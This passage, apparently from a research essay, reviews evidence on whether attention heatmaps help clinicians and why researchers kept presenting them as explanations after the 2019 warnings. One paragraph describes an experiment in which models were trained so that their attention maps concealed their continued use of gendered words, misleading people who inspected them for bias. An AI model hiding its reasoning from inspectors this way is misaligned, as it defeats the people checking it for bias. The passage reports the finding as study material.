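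Jungmann's result also suggests that a more faithful map isn't necessarily more helpful. Occlusion measures how the output changes when parts of the image are hidden, so it should reflect the model better than raw attention does. But the maps mostly highlighted the edge of the tumour, while the radiologists were looking for features such as asymmetry. The radiologists were wrong in 55% of the changes they made based on the map alone. With two possible answers, that should have lowered accuracy, so the 55% may be an average over readers who made different numbers of changes. Three of the four radiologists still valued the map as a check on the model.

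Results from working hospitals conflict. Ud Din and colleagues describe a trial in which 45 emergency physicians received model predictions and Grad-CAM maps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19 pneumonia, and did not change their diagnoses. A three-centre study of narrowed neck arteries that also used Grad-CAM reported a significant improvement.

### When the model is wrong

Over-reliance, which means following wrong advice, was severe in the mammography experiment. The radiologists graded 78% of breasts correctly when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues had planted the errors, so the drop is not simply due to images that are hard for both people and models. Heatmaps did not significantly change the radiologists' errors.

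In Rainey's study, the model was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. On the nine it got wrong, participants' accuracy fell from 62.3% to 58.8% after they saw the Grad-CAM map, and to 57.5% after they saw the model's answer. The drop was larger among students, from 59.0% to 53.3% and then 49.4%. On examinations with a fracture or other problem, accuracy fell significantly after participants saw the map alone, from 65.9% to 57.6% in the paper's main comparison (another table gives a smaller drop, from 62.7% to 58.5%). Participants did not yet know the model's answer, so they were using the map only as a guide to where to look. Many were also using a phone, which is poorly suited to finding fractures.

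In a study by Wollek and colleagues, heatmaps did little to help radiologists detect pneumothoraces that the model had missed. Based on the published counts, the radiologists detected the pneumothorax in 49 of 120 such readings (41%) before seeing a map and in 51 (43%) afterwards. When the model was right, they detected 77% before and 79% after. The gap between these two groups must come partly from the missed images being harder to read, and the figures combine attention-based maps with Grad-CAM and a few artificial maps.

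In a randomised survey published in 2023, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations help hospital clinicians recognise when a model relies on irrelevant information. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians received predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions alone, for patients with acute respiratory failure. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not undo the loss. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations openly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These were not attention maps, but the result suggests that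 a faithful map may not be enough to protect clinicians from a biased model.

### Can a good-looking map vouch for a prediction?

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, studied how the quality of an explanation affects trust. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students, who were not expected to be specialist radiologists, to judge 80 chest X-rays each with help from a model that was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 cases with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. Three radiologists had separately rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained.

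Written explanations alone led to significant over-reliance. Adding a heatmap reduced it, and the combination was the most useful format, which is the best result for heatmaps in any of these experiments. But the benefit depended on whether the quality of the explanation matched that of the prediction. A poor explanation helped people notice when the model was wrong, but discouraged them from agreeing when it was right. A clinically sound explanation misled people into agreeing with wrong predictions.

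The participants were in effect using the explanation to decide whether to believe the model. That works only if good-looking explanations tend to accompany correct predictions. *Can Physician Judgment Enhance Model Trustworthiness?* (Kobayashi, Takamizawa and colleagues, 2023) tested this for attention maps combined with gradients. The study's transformer used MRI scans and clinical data to predict whether rectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. Expert physicians scored how well each map agreed with the information they had relied on.

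The researchers then trained a second model to estimate how likely each prediction was to be correct, based on how much the predicted probability varied when they slightly altered the input. Adding the physicians' agreement scores made no significant difference. On this task, an expert's approval of the map therefore added no measurable information about whether to trust the prediction. The study covered only one model and one disease, but it used attention maps and was the right kind of test.

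Wollek's usefulness ratings raise the same concern. The radiologists found the attention-based maps useful in 99 of 210 readings and the Grad-CAM maps useful in 82. Of those 17 extra favourable ratings, 14 came from cases where the model was wrong. The ratings don't show whether the maps helped by exposing the errors or made wrong predictions look reasonable. The radiologists did say afterwards that they had noticed the model's reliance on chest tubes, which gives some support to the first explanation.

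### A highlighter or a reason

The best defense of heatmaps is still that a heatmap used as a highlighter doesn't have to show faithfully what the model relied on, as long as the doctor judges what it marks. Faithfulness can even make a heatmap less useful, because one that faithfully highlights a chest tube, as some of Wollek's did, doesn't show a radiologist where the trapped air is.

This is a good argument for highlighting, but it gives no reason to prefer attention over other ways of choosing what to highlight. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025) compared attention weights with the words people had marked to explain why one everyday sentence follows from another. The weights matched those words only loosely, while a simple score for similarity of meaning matched them reasonably well. Someone who wants a highlighter should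 compare attention with simple alternatives like this and use whichever saves the most time.

The critics' best reply concerns how the map is presented. A caption saying that the model based its diagnosis on the bright region may lead readers to trust an untested attention map more than they should. A caption saying only "look here first" makes a much weaker claim. Researchers could show the same maps under both captions, include cases where the model is wrong, and measure reading time and errors separately. If the weaker caption saved as much time with less over-reliance, hospitals could keep using the maps to direct attention without presenting them as explanations.

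## Why the warnings changed practice so little

Nobody has directly tested why researchers in medicine and biology kept presenting attention heatmaps as explanations after 2019. There is decent evidence that fields communicated poorly, that the dispute over such explanations had no clear winner, that reporting guidelines were weakly enforced, and that researchers tended to publish only the examples that worked. All four conditions would favour the practice, but it is conjecture that any of them kept the heatmaps in use.

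It is also uncertain how little the warnings achieved, since the use of attention might have grown even faster without them.

### Did applied researchers hear the warning?

Perhaps people who study tissue slides or genomes don't read NLP conference papers. In *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022), Bibal, Cardon and colleagues reviewed the work that followed the exchange between Jain and Wallace on one side and Wiegreffe and Pinter on the other. They found that most researchers who joined the debate didn't cite work outside their own area, and some didn't cite work within it. General surveys of attention, where an outsider might look first, mentioned the dispute only briefly. Doctors and biologists probably missed even more of these papers, if specialists were missing them too.

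Some applied researchers knew about the warnings. Jain and colleagues had repeated the tests on hospital notes in 2019. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the criticism in the same review that recommends attention, so lack of awareness can't explain their recommendation.

Papers on explainable AI in medicine also draw heavily on computer science. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, collected 5,199 papers on explainable AI published up to the end of 2022 and found that the medical ones cite the computer science ones far more often than the reverse. Medical researchers could therefore have learned of the warnings through the computer science literature, though these figures don't show whether they did. The ten computer science papers in the collection that others in that field cite most include those that introduced LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, but none is about attention.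 A medical researcher who followed the most common references could learn several ways to explain a model without coming across the warnings.

AI researchers apparently don't tend to ignore critical papers. *Did AI get more negative recently?* (2022) reports that papers with a clearly negative stance receive more citations than the average paper from the same year, although this may be because well-known researchers write a disproportionate share of them. In biomedicine, however, *Citation concept analysis (CCA)* (2019) quotes a 2009 study in which Greenberg traced one scientific belief through 242 papers and 675 citations. Authors tended not to cite papers that refuted or weakened the belief, and papers with no data of their own spread it further. Reviews that repeat the claim that attention aids interpretability could spread it in the same way, but nobody has traced its citations as Greenberg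 did for the biomedical belief.

### A dispute that looked like a draw

An author who knows about the 2019 papers can cite both the warning and the reply, call the question open, and still print the heatmap. Chen and colleagues, for example, cite both sides in their advice to biologists and leave the question open. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side.

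The experiments that Bibal and colleagues review are mixed enough to support almost any view. Neely and colleagues compared attention with five other explanation methods and found only slight agreement among all of them. Weak agreement with gradients, which Jain and Wallace had counted against attention, may therefore be a poor test. Vashishth and colleagues found that whether attention weights explain a model's reasoning depends on the task. Changing the learned weights substantially hurt performance in translation and in tasks that compare two texts. When a recurrent model classified a single text, attention acted more like a gate, and the weights did not explain the model's reasoning. Predicting readmission from a hospital note is also single-text classification, so clinical researchers who used recurrent models for it had more reason for caution than the debate as a whole suggests.

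An experiment by Pruthi and colleagues, also in the review, showed that attention heatmaps can hide a model's bias from people looking for it. They trained models on data where gendered words such as pronouns helped predict the answer, and penalised the models for putting attention on those words. The words disappeared from the attention maps, but the models kept using them, and people who looked at the maps wrongly concluded that the models were unbiased.

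Applied authors could also reasonably doubt that the debate concerned their work. Almost all the experiments used text, and neither of the 2019 papers tested a transformer. One survey that Bibal and colleagues discuss warns that findings about attention on images may not hold for text. Someone who builds a vision transformer for X-rays can likewise argue that findings about text may not hold for images.

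If it is unclear whether the warning applies to X-ray models, it is equally unclear whether their attention heatmaps can be trusted. Researchers who consider the question open could run a causal test on their new model. Citing Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply, "Attention is not not Explanation", as permission to use heatmaps misreads it, since they told people who want one faithful explanation to be careful with attention.

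There seems to be no published count of how applied papers cite Jain and Wallace, so it is unknown how often they do so only in passing. Bibal and colleagues chose papers that explicitly build on both sides of the debate, which excludes passing mentions.

The closest evidence concerns interpretability research as a whole. For *From Insights to Actions* (2024), Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues built a citation graph of 185,384 papers, starting from everything published at two leading NLP conferences between 2018 and 2023, and surveyed 138 people in the field. They found that other researchers cite influential work on interpretability and analysis mostly as background, less often for its methods, and least often to compare results, while highly cited papers on other topics are cited mostly for their methods. Of the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability, 28 were not strongly influenced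 by any interpretability paper, although such papers often cite interpretability work.

So a paper can be well known without changing what its readers do. A background citation takes one sentence and leaves the experiments as they were, and a warning seems especially easy to cite like this because it offers no new tool to use. (That last step is conjecture. Mosbach and colleagues did not separate warnings from other papers.)

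The survey by Mosbach and colleagues gives a more favourable picture. Among respondents who don't work on interpretability, 60% said interpretability research gives them ideas for their own research and 65% said it changes how they think about what models can do. Only nine of the 138 respondents said it doesn't affect their work. But people who answer a survey about interpretability probably care about it more than most, and only one respondent was an industry practitioner who doesn't do research. Mosbach and colleagues also deliberately left out effects on other fields, so their findings apply to medicine and biology only by analogy.

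### Convenience

Bastings and Filippova asked in 2020 why anyone would use attention weights as explanations when methods designed for that purpose exist. Bibal and colleagues give two answers, one of which is that a model learns attention weights to perform well, so it would be useful if the same weights could also explain the model without an additional tool.

The largest study of which methods people choose is Calderon and Reichart's *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2025). They searched a database of research papers and kept 14,676 whose title or abstract contained both a term about language processing and a term about explanation. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then labelled each title and abstract three times for relevance, field and kind of method, and they used the majority answer. This left 2,009 relevant papers from 2015 to 2024. One of the researchers checked 100 papers by hand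 and found that Gemini was right about 96% of those it had marked as relevant. The researcher and Gemini agreed on the kind of method for 92%.

The table shows how the methods differ between NLP (which here includes the rest of computer science) and other fields.

| Kind of method | NLP (1,495 papers) | Other fields (514 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attributions, including attention | 32.8% | 39.0% |
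| LIME and SHAP | 4.3% | 9.6% |
| Explanations written in ordinary language | 14.8% | 15.0% |
| Probing (predicting a property from a model's internal vectors) | 11.2% | 6.2% |
| Mechanistic interpretability (studying a network's internal parts) | 11.2% | 1.8% |
| Clustering | 2.3% | 9.7% |
| Adversarial attacks (small input changes that flip the answer) | 5.1% | 0.8% |

Researchers outside NLP used LIME and SHAP about twice as often as NLP researchers did, and clustering about four times as often, but they rarely used mechanistic interpretability. Two thirds of the healthcare papers explained single cases, which is what a doctor with a patient wants. In neuroscience, where researchers usually look for general patterns, a quarter did. Methods based on causal reasoning were rare everywhere, at 5.2% in NLP and 2.0% in healthcare.

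Calderon and Reichart give two reasons for the differences. People who use models without developing them care less about the internal parts, and they prefer methods with easy, well-documented software, such as LIME and SHAP. The second reason is plausible, but Calderon and Reichart did not measure how easy any software was to use or ask people why they chose it. Popularity could also lead to better software, because popular methods attract people who write good software for them. Comparing a method's use before and after the release of a convenient package would help to distinguish between these explanations.

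None of this measures how often attention is used. Calderon and Reichart counted LIME and SHAP separately but grouped attention with gradients and methods that alter the input, so attention could make up most of the 39% or very little of it. In NLP, the share of feature attributions fell from about 45% in 2017 to about 30% in 2024. The warnings may have caused this fall, but so may the growth of explanations written in ordinary language, which rose from about 10% to 25% over the same years.

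The study also covers only models that process text, and it counts only what a paper's title and abstract mention. It would probably miss a paper that prints a heatmap but doesn't mention it there. One line in the instructions to Gemini can even be read as excluding papers that use a method only to explain their own results. The wording was probably a mistake, but those are the papers that matter most for attention.

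Calderon and Reichart classify attention as a method that scores the input, on the grounds that each internal vector typically stands for its own word. Mixing between positions undermines this assumption. The same assumption may also explain why heatmaps appeal to people with no interest in a network's internals. The weights are internal, but once drawn over a note or a scan they look like information about the patient.

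If convenience helps explain why researchers choose attention, it is more likely because attention saves them effort than because it saves computing time. Drawing a transformer's attention weights may take only a few lines of code and no decisions about how to hide part of the input. Computing time alone can't explain the choice, because gradient methods are also fast, and SHAP is more common than attention in the broad medical reviews even though it takes more computation.

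A recent shift toward explanations written in ordinary language fits this idea, because asking a model to explain itself is even easier than plotting its attention. Among the 2023 and 2024 papers from outside NLP, 48.7% of those that used a large language model relied on such explanations, compared with 6.2% of the others. Heatmaps could therefore become less common in work on clinical text even if nobody heeds the warnings, and the replacement isn't obviously better. Calderon and Reichart call its rapid adoption concerning, because researchers still dispute whether these explanations are reliable.

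### What guidelines and laws require

CLAIM, a widely used checklist for papers on AI in medical imaging, has had an item on explanation since 2020. The 2020 version required authors to report both their methods for explainability and how they had validated them. The suspicion that journals and regulators demand explanations but never ask whether they are true is therefore partly wrong for medical imaging.

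*Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) combines earlier reviews that had checked 421 imaging studies item by item. Fewer than half of the relevant studies satisfied the explanation item, one of eleven items with compliance that low. Median compliance across all items was 68%. Reporting of the explanation item improved over the whole period from 1997 to 2024, but showed no noticeable upward trend after the checklist came out.

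The figure probably understates the problem, because the analysis counted partly reported items as reported, so a paper that described its heatmaps without validating them could have passed. Validating an explanation also doesn't have to include testing whether it is faithful. An author could compare the heatmap with a box drawn by a radiologist and reasonably believe that this was enough.

Checklists also have little effect when nobody verifies them. The European Society of Radiology summarises a review of 118 papers in *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging*. Only 12 papers supplied a completed CLAIM checklist, while 70 mentioned following it without giving proof. When the reviewers compared the authors' claims with the papers, an average of 81% were supported.

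The current *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) does not require heatmaps. It asks authors to describe explanation methods "if applied", and lets them mark an item as not applicable. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for reporting clinical prediction models, has no item devoted to explanation methods. So guidelines can't be why authors include heatmaps, though weak enforcement may be part of why authors can publish them without testing them.

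Laws create more demand for explanations. Calderon and Reichart point to the "right to explanation" associated with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. In the United States, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a medical device if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify.

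None of these laws mentions attention maps or sets a test of faithfulness. The American rule arguably requires faithfulness without using the term, because a clinician shown highlighted words can review the basis of a recommendation only if those words really were the basis. A developer might still hope that the highlighted words will pass for it.

Legal demand may have kept attention maps in use, but this is conjecture. It was probably not the original cause, because Choi and colleagues published RETAIN in 2016 and Mullenbach and colleagues published CAML in 2018, before CLAIM or the AI Act existed. Requests from individual journal reviewers might matter more. Many researchers will recognise the comment that a model is a "black box" and needs some interpretation. A heatmap is a quick reply, but there is no count of how often this happens.

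### Publishing the examples that worked

The evidence of selective reporting is strongest in genomics, where a survey by Zhou and colleagues found that papers seldom mention failures. Zhou's team attributes part of this to confirmation bias. People who inspect maps by eye tend to remember the ones that match their expectations and dismiss the rest as noise, so researchers can produce a misleading figure without intending to.

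Readers can't tell from a few chosen heatmaps how often a model's attention matches known biology. Suppose it matches in 10% of 200 test sequences. That gives 20 good examples, and the figure needs only three. A model whose attention matched in 90% of the sequences would produce a figure that looked just the same. Readers who see only the figure will think the method works, and some will use it in their next paper.

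Selection also affects whether a paper includes heatmaps at all. A team can include heatmaps that look right and leave out ones that look wrong, since the model's accuracy is the main result and can be published without them. The published record would then make attention look reliable even if no author had picked favorable examples.

However, researchers do publish tests and criticism, including the negative results from every field in the preceding sections. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) found a growing number of papers that apply or evaluate existing explanation methods without introducing a new one, and suggests that awareness of evaluation has increased. But there were only 49 papers in this group. A biologist is also more likely to see successful heatmaps in biology journals than an evaluation at a machine learning conference.

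There is therefore good evidence that selective reporting is common in genomics, though the evidence is not specific to attention. It is reasonable to infer that selective reporting sustains the use of attention, but nobody has tested this.

### The same pictures with softer claims

The warnings may have changed how authors describe attention maps, a change that counts of methods can't detect. Vig and colleagues, who studied protein models, and Alghamdi and colleagues, who studied retinal photographs, both printed attention maps but warned against reading them as causal explanations. If many authors responded this way, the warnings worked better than the number of heatmaps suggests, because a heatmap with an accurate caption does little harm.

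It is also easy to find papers that endorse attention as an explanation without any such warning, such as those by Cantone and colleagues in 2023 and by Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle in 2026. A handful of quotations can't establish a trend in either direction.

A caveat in the discussion section may also have little effect if the abstract still describes the model as interpretable, because many readers get no further than the abstract and the figures. Writing that attention is not causal may even make authors feel free to interpret the bright regions as if it were. A reviewer could check whether this happens by comparing the strongest claim in each paper's abstract with the weakest one in its discussion.

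### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations could be true at once. Most seem at first to predict the same result, many untested heatmaps, but they differ in what they predict when circumstances change.

| Explanation | A result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Authors had not heard the warning | Authors who learn of it test their next heatmap or drop it |
| Authors consider the question open | They cite both sides, and stop using the maps after a clear negative result in their own field |
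| Attention is convenient | Use falls when the weights become harder to extract, whatever the authors believe |
| Journals and regulators want an explanation | Heatmaps are missing from first drafts and appear after a reviewer asks for one |
| Only successes reach print | Researchers who see randomly chosen maps are less willing to use attention than those who see the authors' favourites |
| Authors softened their claims | Captions became more cautious after 2019, and more so for attention than for SHAP |

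Some of this can be checked by reading existing documents. Published peer reviews would show who asked for a heatmap, and preprints would show whether it was there before review. The comparison with SHAP in the last row matters because scientists may have become more careful about all explanations, for reasons unrelated to the 2019 papers.

Some fast implementations of attention never store the full table of weights, so a researcher who wants a heatmap has to switch to a slower version or recompute the weights. This creates something close to a natural experiment on whether researchers use heatmaps because they are convenient. If those who use the fast implementations turn to other methods or publish no heatmap at all, convenience was probably a major reason for the practice.

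It would be harder to test whether authors had not heard of the warning. Comparing papers that cite it with papers that don't isn't enough, since careful authors are more likely both to cite it and to test their maps. A journal could instead randomly divide authors who submit an attention heatmap into three groups. One would receive nothing, another a short note about the 2019 findings with instructions for a deletion test, and the third the same note with code that runs the test. If the note alone led to more tests, ignorance was an obstacle. If only the note with code did, the main obstacle was the work involved.
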